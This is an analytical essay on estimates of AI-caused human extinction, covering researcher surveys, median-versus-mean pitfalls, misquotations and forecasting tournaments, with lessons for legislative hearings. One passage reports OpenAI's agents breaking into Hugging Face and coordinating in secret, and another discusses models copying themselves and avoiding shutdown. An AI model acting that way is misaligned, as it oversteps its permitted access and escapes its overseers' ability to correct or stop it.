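Menin would say these reasons don't justify withholding a figure, and she is partly right. Wanting to avoid a bad headline is an ordinary commercial motive, but a legislature has no duty to respect it. A witness can fairly say at one hearing that the company has no agreed figure, but that answer is weaker at the next, because the company has had time to work one out or explain why it won't.

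It is hard to see why Graham could not give the Council the 25% figure that Amodei had given Axios in an interview. He could have said that his chief executive had given that figure for things going really badly, that it was a personal view, and that Anthropic had not adopted it. Because all of this was public, repeating it would have added little to the company's legal risk. The Council could then have asked Graham whether he agreed.

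Anthropic asks the public to trust that it is the careful company, and a spokesperson told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that it remained true to its vision of putting safety first. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who testified in London, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Outsiders can't settle that disagreement while the company keeps its own assessment of the risk private.

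Witnesses have a stronger defence for not giving a number than commercial worries alone. Hassabis declined to give one on a friendly podcast, where he was not under oath and had hours to talk, so it would be unfair to treat every refusal as evasion. Lambert thinks estimates of annihilation are useless. A witness who sincerely agrees with him would mislead a committee by inventing one, especially under a company's name, because people would assume the guess came from research. Whether such estimates are worth having is disputed, but a witness who thinks they are worthless can say so and explain why, and the committee can question that explanation.

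### Other ways to answer

A witness has more choices than a single percentage and "I don't know". The wordings below are invented.

| Kind of reply | What a witness might say |
|---|---|
| A range | "Between 5 and 25% for extinction by 2050." |
| A conditional figure | "About 20% if companies race to superintelligence, and about 4% if they have to prove control first." |
| Words | "Unlikely, but much too likely to ignore." |
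| A written answer | "We have no agreed figure. We'll send you one within 30 days, or our reasons for not having one." |

A range conveys uncertainty, but the witness has to explain where the uncertainty comes from. "Between 5 and 25%" could mean that her colleagues disagree, that she can't choose, or that the answer depends on which law passes. Amodei's 10 to 25% left this unclear. Even a very wide range can be useful. Legg's 5 to 50% lies entirely above the 1% that Dwyer called unacceptable, so anyone who accepts his estimate and shares her standard would consider the risk unacceptable.

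The conditional figures would help a committee most, because the difference between them is an estimate of what a law could achieve. But people forget the condition. Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation that September, gave no number when he wrote that if developers built superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expected humanity to lose control of it permanently. He continued, "If that happens then most people could die." Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quoted him as warning that "Most people could die", leaving out "If that happens then".

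Describing the risk in words instead of numbers is the safest choice for the company, since a witness can repeat what the lawyers have already approved for the prospectus. It is the least useful choice for everyone else, because "could pose existential risks" leaves the probability as open as "very low" did in Anthropic's sabotage report. Avoiding numbers also doesn't reliably keep a company out of the news, as Anthropic's risk factors made headlines without giving a probability of extinction.

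A written answer has the advantages of a reply to a question for the record, but lawyers may remove everything of substance, and the member can't interrupt as they could in a hearing. A committee that accepts an offer to answer in writing should set a deadline and publish whatever it receives.

A company with no agreed figure could answer that letter by surveying its researchers anonymously and sending the committee all their responses, instead of inventing a number. No single employee would have to speak for the firm, and the responses would show whether Marks is right that senior staff worry more. Around 1,400 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July asking the American government to help pace the technology, so plenty of them would probably reply.

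## Surveys that asked AI researchers the same question

In 1972 the British AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists in Britain and America, and one of his questions was about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that about half of those who answered it called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". There is now no way to know what probability respondents meant by "substantial".

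Later surveys asked for percentages. In their best-known result, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something about as bad.

| When | Who answered | Response rate | What they gave a probability for | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | People at an Oxford conference on global catastrophes | Informal poll | Superintelligent AI causes extinction before 2100 | 5% | – |
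| 2012–13 | 170 people from four AI groups | 31% | An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, if human-level AI exists | – | 18% |
| 2016 | 352 conference authors | 21% | Much the same | 5% | – |
| 2022 | 559 of 738 conference authors | 17% | Much the same | 5% | 14% |
| 2022 | 149 of the 738 | 17% | Extinction, or disempowerment as permanent and severe | 5% | 15.7% |
| 2023 | 2,704 of 2,778 authors | 15% | An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, if human-level AI exists | 5% | 9% |
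| 2023 | 1,321 of the 2,778 | 15% | Extinction, or disempowerment as permanent and severe | 5% | 16.2% |

### 2008 to 2013

For the 2008 poll, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University asked people at a conference on global catastrophic risks for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median guess was 5% for extinction caused by superintelligent AI and 19% for extinction from any cause. Many participants worked on dangers other than AI, so this was not really a survey of AI researchers, but it is the only poll in the table with a question about extinction by itself.

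A few years later Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller surveyed people who worked on AI or its theory. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a system that could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents had to assume that such a system would exist and divide 100% among five long-run effects on humanity. On average, they gave 18% to the worst, "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)", and 13% to "On balance bad". Müller and Bostrom added the two and reported a chance of about one in three that things would go badly.

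The 18% depends heavily on who replied.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Mean for existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 18% |
| Two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 8% |

People from the conferences on general intelligence made up a fifth of those invited but over two fifths of those who answered, and they gave the highest estimates. If every group had replied at the same rate and its average had stayed the same, the overall average would have been about 12%. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences behind the first two groups, so people in those groups knew who was asking. Most people in the two more technical groups did not, and their average estimates were less than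 half as high.

### 2016 to 2023

In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, began a series of surveys with a better sampling method. Her team wrote to researchers who had recently published at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, regardless of their views about the future. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 replied. The question resembled Müller and Bostrom's, but the worst outcome was now "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and the machines had to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median probability given for that outcome was 5%.

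The team repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 and added a more direct question about how likely progress in AI was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was again 5%. A different set of respondents saw a version about humans being unable to control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the largest of these surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they wrote to researchers who had published in six venues, up from two in the previous survey. They reached about 18,500 working email addresses, offered $50 for a reply, and received 2,778 replies. The direct question and the version about control each had the same median as the year before. A new version, limited to the next 100 years, had a median of 5%. Grace, Sandkühler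 and colleagues published a peer-reviewed account of the 2022 and 2023 surveys in October 2025.

None of these figures is a probability of extinction alone. The direct question combines extinction with disempowerment, wording Grace chose because she wanted to cover anything that would effectively end humanity. She acknowledges in *FAQ* (2025), a set of replies to critics, that nobody knows how much of the 5% is extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low. Respondents who wrote comments sometimes mentioned other dangers. The surveys can therefore give a committee only a rough upper limit on the chance of everyone dying.

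### Why the mean is three times the median

In 2023 the median answer to the direct question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The median is the middle answer when all the answers stand in order, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of people. Imagine eleven researchers who answer as follows:

0%, 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, **5%**, 10%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 80%

The median is the sixth of the eleven answers, 5%. The answers add up to 179, so the mean is 179/11, or 16.3%. Eight of the answers are below the mean.

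The mean is higher than the median because no answer can be below zero. With a median of 5%, an answer can be at most five points below it but up to 95 points above. The two highest answers in the example account for 130 of the 179 points. If the researcher who answered 80% changed her answer to 20%, the mean would fall to 10.8% and the median would stay the same.

"The average researcher says 5%" and "the average researcher says 16%" can therefore both be true, because "average" can mean either the median or the mean. The median better describes what a typical researcher thinks. But a committee that considers each researcher equally likely to be right should use the mean as its own probability, since the median is the same whether the most worried people said 11% or 99%. The committee would have to accept that the mean depends heavily on a few very high answers, some of which may come from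 people who misread the question or wanted to make a point.

Comparing a mean from one survey with a median from another can suggest a change of opinion that never happened. For example, comparing Müller and Bostrom's mean of 18% in 2013 with the median of 5% in 2016 would suggest that experts became much less worried in three years. Among technical researchers, the mean probability that the 100 most-cited authors gave existential catastrophe in 2013 was 8%, and the mean that conference authors gave "extremely bad" outcomes in 2023 was 9%. The definitions differ, but technical researchers may hardly have changed their minds in a decade.

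Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability researchers gave to "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%. A newspaper could have reported a sharp fall in concern or no change, depending on which figure it used.

### "Half of AI researchers"

In March 2023, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in the New York Times that a 2022 survey had questioned over 700 academics and researchers, and that half had given at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. People who repeated the claim tended to leave out disempowerment, and many people have heard the shorter version, that half of AI researchers give a 10% chance of human extinction.

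The 10% median in the 2022 survey comes from only one question, the version about human control of AI, which 162 of the 738 respondents answered.

| The popular claim | What the 2022 respondents said |
|---|---|
| "Half of AI researchers" | Half of the 162 people who saw this version, among 738 who replied and over 4,000 who got an invitation |
| "give a 10% chance" | They gave 10% or more |
| "of extinction" | Of extinction, or disempowerment as permanent and severe |
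| "from AI" | From humans being unable to control advanced AI |

Another 149 people answered the version that didn't mention control, and their median was 5%. It would have been equally justified to report that half of AI researchers put the danger at 5% or less.

Another result from the same survey gives the claim some support. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance. However, they were assuming that machines would one day outperform people at everything, and extinction was only an example of what "extremely bad" might mean.

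The larger 2023 survey gives a fairer figure than "half". Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave a probability of at least 10%.

Even Grace and colleagues are inconsistent about the threshold. They write in one place that these respondents gave "greater than" 10%, but their chart counts everyone who gave 10% or higher. The difference matters because people tend to choose round numbers, such as 10%. Of the eleven imaginary researchers, five (45%) gave at least 10%, but only three (27%) gave more than 10%.

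Academic papers have made similar mistakes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that researchers estimate "a mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years", but omits that the figure also covers disempowerment and that the median was 5%. It then compares this with individual figures, including Paul Christiano's 46%, which was for humanity irreversibly spoiling its future in some way. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) states that 10% of Grace's experts named 2026 as the year when AI would exceed human performance. The surveys report the year by which the pooled forecast gives a 10% chance of this happening, not the share of experts who named that year.

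One sentence is enough to quote these surveys properly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for halting the race to superintelligence, so exaggerating the results would have helped its case. It reports that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, and adds that this was conditional on AI that can outperform humans on all tasks.

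### Who chooses to answer

About 85% of the people Grace contacted in 2023 didn't reply. They may have been less worried than those who did, in which case the survey overstated concern. Some sceptics have refused to take part in such surveys. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that he wouldn't think of answering "such a biased questionnaire", and that discussing imminent superintelligence was misguided. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in Grace's survey a decade later. It also reported objections to making respondents assume that the machines would exist.

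A small difference in views between the researchers who responded and those who didn't could move the median. In 2023, 58% of respondents put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 5% or more. If fewer than 49% of nonrespondents would have done the same, the median for everyone contacted would be below 5%. But for the median to fall to zero, most nonrespondents would have to think such an outcome practically impossible.

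Müller and Bostrom tried to find out what the people who hadn't replied to their survey thought. They picked 28 of them, pressed them by email and got three more answers, which is too few to draw a conclusion from.

Grace has better evidence that views on extinction did not skew who responded. Her invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so most people couldn't have based their decision to reply on those views. About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so few people quit when extinction came up. Her most convincing check looks at respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to be activists, and their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%.

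She also found that women took part at about two thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were underrepresented too, and had higher median estimates for extinction or disempowerment. These biases shift the results in different directions and are probably small.

A response rate of 15% is ordinary for a survey of this size, and self-selection is likely to be a much bigger problem in a survey that anyone can join. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers when the organisers of a Harvard event asked their audience a slightly altered version of the direct question. The mean before the talks was 50.5%, over three times the mean among the researchers Grace surveyed. The audience weren't AI researchers and the alterations may have raised the figure, but most of the gap probably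 reflects who chooses to attend an event about AI and extinction.

### Who asks, and who pays

Bostrom had a stake in his survey with Müller. They told the experts in the invitation that he would use their answers in his forthcoming book *Superintelligence*, which argues that the danger is real. This gave researchers who thought the topic was silly a good reason not to reply, though it doesn't make the answers false.

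Scientific American raised a similar worry about AI Impacts and its links to effective altruism. That movement tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and it increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the money goes to respondents, to get answers from people who wouldn't otherwise bother.

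Her reply addresses bribery, but a more likely problem is that funders can choose researchers who already think extinction is worth asking about, and who then decide which questions to include. This survey also covered misinformation, inequality and authoritarian rule, and more respondents called misinformation a substantial or extreme concern (86%) than anything else on the list. The survey team registered its analysis plan in advance and published its questions. In December 2024 AI Impacts also released the code for a reanalysis, so readers can check the arithmetic. Nobody has shown that the funding changed the results.

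### Building AI and forecasting it

Researchers who build AI systems may be no better than anyone else at predicting what AI will do to the world. Grace and colleagues write that they know of no unusual forecasting skill among their respondents, and that experts in other fields have often forecast badly. The pooled forecast for when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Some of that change was a sensible response to ChatGPT and GPT-4, but a forecast that moved 13 years in about one year can't have been very reliable.

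Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* provides some evidence on the other side. It checked predictions from a different group, many of them junior AI professionals. Their median forecast for benchmarks related to AI research was mostly accurate, and three quarters of them had also given over a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. This counts against the idea that the most worried people know nothing about the technology, though accurate forecasts of next year's benchmark scores don't show that they are right about extinction.

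AI researchers have relevant knowledge about whether someone will build superintelligence and whether people could control it. But whether losing control would kill everyone depends on biology, weapons, food supplies and how governments behave in an emergency, and publishing a paper at NeurIPS doesn't make someone an expert in any of those subjects.

Grace's best defence is that the surveys can be useful without producing an accurate forecast. People used to say that nobody who works in AI was worried about extinction, and she has shown that this is false. A senator who hears that claim from a witness can use the surveys to correct it, but they are much less useful for judging whether the risk is 1% or 15%.

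### Quick answers

Participants in Grace's survey spent about 15 minutes on a long list of topics, so most can't have spent more than a minute or two on extinction. Members of an expert panel described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote out their reasons.

Many researchers also don't know the arguments they are implicitly judging. Field surveyed 111 people who worked on or studied AI, and 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to avoid being switched off and to gain resources. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard of it. The people who knew least about such ideas were also the least worried.

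Field suggests that explaining the concepts better would help. That may be true, but the causation could easily run the other way, because people who find the subject far-fetched have little reason to read about it. His sample is also small. He emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied. Safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship in Cambridge, were only 9% of the total.

It is tempting to conclude that a hasty 5% means nothing, and that people choose it as a polite way of saying "very unlikely". Grace doubts this. Someone who really believed the chance was one in a million would presumably have written 0% or 1%. She also found that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures, so there is no sign that reflection makes the worry go away. (Worried people may of course reflect more.)

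However, her answers to two of the objections are in tension. To show that activists aren't behind the 5%, she points out that the median was the same among respondents who had barely considered the question. This is a good argument about bias, but it also confirms that many of the survey responses are first impressions.

### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

The figures from October 2023 appear to be the latest from a broad sample of researchers. Grace ran the survey again in 2024 and wrote a year later that the results were coming soon, but in May 2026 the AI Impacts blog still had no post about them. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, a paper from November 2026, put the direct question to 241 AI models and still used the 2023 researchers for comparison. (The models presumably learned from text that discusses these very surveys, so their 10% isn't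 an independent opinion.)

Newer surveys have mostly asked other questions or other people. Field asked how far people agreed with nine statements, and found two broad outlooks. One group sees AI as a tool that its owners can switch off if it misbehaves, while the other expects advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that those risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. The two answers are compatible. For example, someone who puts the chance at 2% could find that concerning and still think that people who say 50% are overstating it.

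A team at University College London surveyed over 4,000 AI researchers, more than Grace did in 2023, but with a response rate of only 4% by Grace's account. The team's own article, by Karanam, is titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. That needn't contradict a median of 5%, since a researcher could put the probability of extinction at 5% and still be more concerned about misinformation, which she sees every day.

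People who work on preventing the danger give much higher numbers. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 people invited to a summit on the subject in February 2026. Their median for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. One reader pointed out that such a group selects for high concern, since people who don't believe in the danger rarely make a career of preventing it. But the group has spent far longer on the question than a typical conference author. The survey doesn't show how much of the gap comes from selection and how much from knowledge.

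The clearest sign that researchers' views have changed is in their answers about policy. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked what pace of AI progress would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose slower than the current speed while 38% chose faster. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle) reported a new survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The wording and respondents differ, so the percentages are not directly comparable. A majority for slowing down would still be new, but it could have formed without any change in researchers' estimates of the probability of extinction. A researcher who has always said 5% may have decided that 5% is too much risk to accept.

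## Forecasting tournaments: what changes when people have months to answer

Grace's respondents probably spent a minute or two on the extinction question. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gave 169 people about four months to discuss it along with other threats to humanity. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, someone with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions, put it at 0.38%. The two groups had read each other's arguments and could earn money by being persuasive, but their estimates still differed by a factor of about eight.

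### How the tournament worked

About half the participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were superforecasters. They had shown their skill in earlier contests, on questions such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost. The others were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained the design to the 80,000 Hours podcast in an episode by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *#200*. It had four stages:

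1. Everyone made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Participants joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts.
3. The institute merged the teams, so that the two kinds had to argue with each other, and everyone revised again.
4. Each team looked at what other teams had concluded and made its last changes.

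Participants wrote out their reasons at every stage, and produced about five million words.

Karger's team spent about six months on definitions. They defined extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000, which is slightly broader than the death of every human being. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Everyone had to give forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100, whereas Menin's witnesses in New York could each have had a different deadline in mind.

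The weak point was the choice of experts. Around 500 people applied, and Karger calls those who took part a convenience sample of people willing to give four months to the project. A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes the full report as saying that 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That probably raised the experts' risk estimates. The superforecasters also selected themselves. Three told Karger that they thought the risks were too small to be worth forecasting and would rather do something else.

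### Paying people to be right about 2100

A forecasting tournament normally pays whoever proves most accurate, but hardly anyone will work harder today for a bonus in 2100. Before this tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that the usual format suits extinction badly because feedback comes so slowly.

For short-range questions, the institute set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030. It used a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best on average by stating what they really believe. The Brier score is one example, and lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes an event has a 3% chance and says so, her expected score is 0.03 × 0.97² + 0.97 × 0.03², or 0.0291. If she says 10%, it is 0.0340, and if she says zero, 0.0300. Her honest answer has the best expected score, but it beats zero by less than a thousandth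 of a point. Even if somebody could pay out in 2100, the Brier score would give her almost no reason to think hard about whether the chance of extinction was 3% or 0.38%.

Persuasion had its own reward. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had helped them most, and the winners got cash prizes.

The institute used reciprocal scoring for the distant questions. Participants gave their own forecasts, then predicted the superforecasters' and experts' forecasts, and scored well if those predictions were close. The idea is that if a group tends to reason well, the best way to predict its answer is to reason well yourself. Karger and his colleagues had tested this on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that would soon have answers. A third earned nothing for accuracy, a third earned money for being close to the truth, and a third earned money for being close to a group of superforecasters.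 The last two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the first.

Nobody can run that test on extinction, and the group whose answers are being predicted might be badly wrong about it. The headline figures of 3% and 0.38% are also participants' own beliefs, which earned them no money directly.

The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts were less worried about extinction by AI. The median probability was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters at this task and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives good reasons for caution. The top fifth of the AI experts was only five people. The superforecasters did better mainly at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members had spent years discussing forecasts with one another.

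### What they forecast, and how little it moved

| Median forecast | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

People often quote 6% and 1% from this tournament, which are the experts' and superforecasters' medians for extinction from any cause by 2100. These are easy to confuse with the AI figures, as Karger did later in the same interview.

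Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%. They agreed on this risk, for which geologists and astronomers have a long record of impacts to count. The experts were more pessimistic than the other group about risks that have no such record.

The AI figures changed somewhat over four months of argument. At the start, the AI experts' private median for extinction by 2100 was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the gap had fallen from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. It is unclear how much of the change came from persuasion. Karger mentions that news about AI safety during those months may have reassured people. The experts' median could also have fallen because more worried experts left, since about half the experts dropped out, compared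 with a fifth of the superforecasters.

Some of the arguments were poor. Karger saw one expert base a forecast on Toby Ord's book, and a superforecaster reply that this was one random philosopher's opinion and no evidence at all. One participant later recalled that feedback usually took more than a week to arrive, and that their teammates were just a dozen mostly anonymous usernames.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely when there was less risk of being proved wrong. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were. This explanation fits the data, but an unbiased person who expects AI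 to become dangerous only once it is much more capable would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

The two groups disagreed less about AI's abilities than about its effects. The experts expected an advanced AI system, strictly defined, by 2046, and the superforecasters expected one by 2060. The experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2 or 3%. Superforecasters tended to think that regulation and caution would slow everything down. They also pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would gain little by hunting them down.

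In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters and AI experts gave higher probabilities of extinction by 2100 when asked to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, but the rise may come largely from the question's wording. The superforecasters' median went from 0.225% to 1%, which Hadshar reports as a quadrupling of their AI risk, and the AI experts' went from 2% to 6%. The new question asked for the probability of "human extinction" without naming a cause, and superforecasters and experts had already given exactly 1% and 6% for extinction from all causes, with no assumption about AI.

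### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

One criticism of the tournament was that participants had covered too many subjects to argue properly about any of them. In April and May 2023, Josh Rosenberg, Karger and their colleagues therefore ran a smaller study on AI alone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, published in March 2024, describes 22 participants. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The eleven worried participants were all experts, recommended by effective altruists and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

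The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between the two groups is not evidence of how far experts in general disagree. At the start, the median sceptic gave AI a 0.10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried participant gave it 25%. They then spent eight weeks reading, forecasting, writing to each other and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, and many of those who had changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the arguments.

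Misunderstanding doesn't explain this, since each side could summarise the other's case well. The organisers also looked for disagreements about the next few years by asking participants to find cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change somebody's mind about 2100. Learning the answer to one of the best cruxes would be expected to close the 22.7-point gap between the two sides by only 1.2 points.

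A question about dangerous abilities shows why the cruxes had so little effect. The question was whether METR or a similar body would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. According to Karger, the sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance of happening. For their beliefs to be consistent, the absence of a finding would have to lower their estimate to about 0.09%, because 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.09% is roughly 0.1%. The sceptics therefore had to expect that their estimate would almost certainly barely change.

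OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face and coordinated in secret. This doesn't settle the question, because it isn't a finding by METR that a model has all three abilities. But it looks like the kind of real-world demonstration that the sceptics said would impress them more than theory, and somebody should ask them whether it has.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work. But when asked what year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. The worried group put the chance of at least one of a set of terrible outcomes from AI within the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

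This near-agreement is easy to exaggerate, because the set of outcomes included a halving of the population and a collapse in human wellbeing as well as extinction. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, which is about 19 times their 0.12% for existential catastrophe. They must think that most of the danger comes later, that most of the terrible outcomes would stop short of existential catastrophe, or both. A government would want to know which, because it would have more time to prepare if the danger comes later.

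The other source of disagreement was what to expect when nothing similar has happened before. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The worried group also trusted arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought a bad guide to the future. One reader of the study defended the worried group by arguing that anybody who predicts a break with history has to explain how it would happen, which takes several steps. Another replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that an argument's failure to persuade people with a good forecasting record should count against it. The second reader's case is stronger, though a good record on elections and gold prices does not show that someone can forecast new technology.

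### Checking the forecasts against events

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups did poorly on the AI questions.

| What happened | Chance superforecasters gave it | Chance experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
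| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on every row. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But the same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four, so the evidence is much weaker than that.

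Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts did worse. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, but were closer to the truth only on AI. The typical forecaster in each group did no better than a simple formula that assumed nothing would change.

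The institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose views on extinction to trust, but it found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and how worried they were about 2100. Karger had expected a muddled result because worried and unworried participants had made similar forecasts for the next few years, so their accuracy could not differ much. The next large batch of questions can be scored in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts put the probability at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%.

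### The continuing panel

Since 2025 the institute has also run a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public who answer new questions every month. In the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems. Ten months later OpenAI published a solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

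Experts and superforecasters on the panel have moved closer together, which months of argument did not achieve. In April and May 2026, the panel repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The gap halved in nine months, presumably because both groups were watching the same news.

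Superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than experts do. The median member of each group gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Both groups thought that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert about three and a half hours, but before the survey closed in May, METR had already measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at three hours and six minutes.

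The scale measures importance, so none of this shows agreement about danger. AI could be as important as electricity without killing anyone. In the same survey, 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

The date question also needs careful reading, because it asks panellists to predict what other panellists will one day say, rather than what will happen. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched the panel, critics noticed that its report had blurred this distinction for another question, and the institute corrected it. The discussion is under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

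The panel's next survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, returned to catastrophe, covering the chance of AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population. Quoting an answer to that question as a probability of extinction would greatly exaggerate the forecasters' estimate of extinction risk. In 2022, the experts' figure for a catastrophe on this scale was four times their figure for extinction. For the superforecasters, the ratio was more than five.

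### What a committee can borrow

Giving experts more time did not settle the matter in 2022, and in 2023 people who spent up to 100 hours on AI alone barely changed their estimates. A Senate committee that gave its witnesses months to reply, rather than seconds, should therefore expect well-explained figures that still differ by a factor of eight or more.

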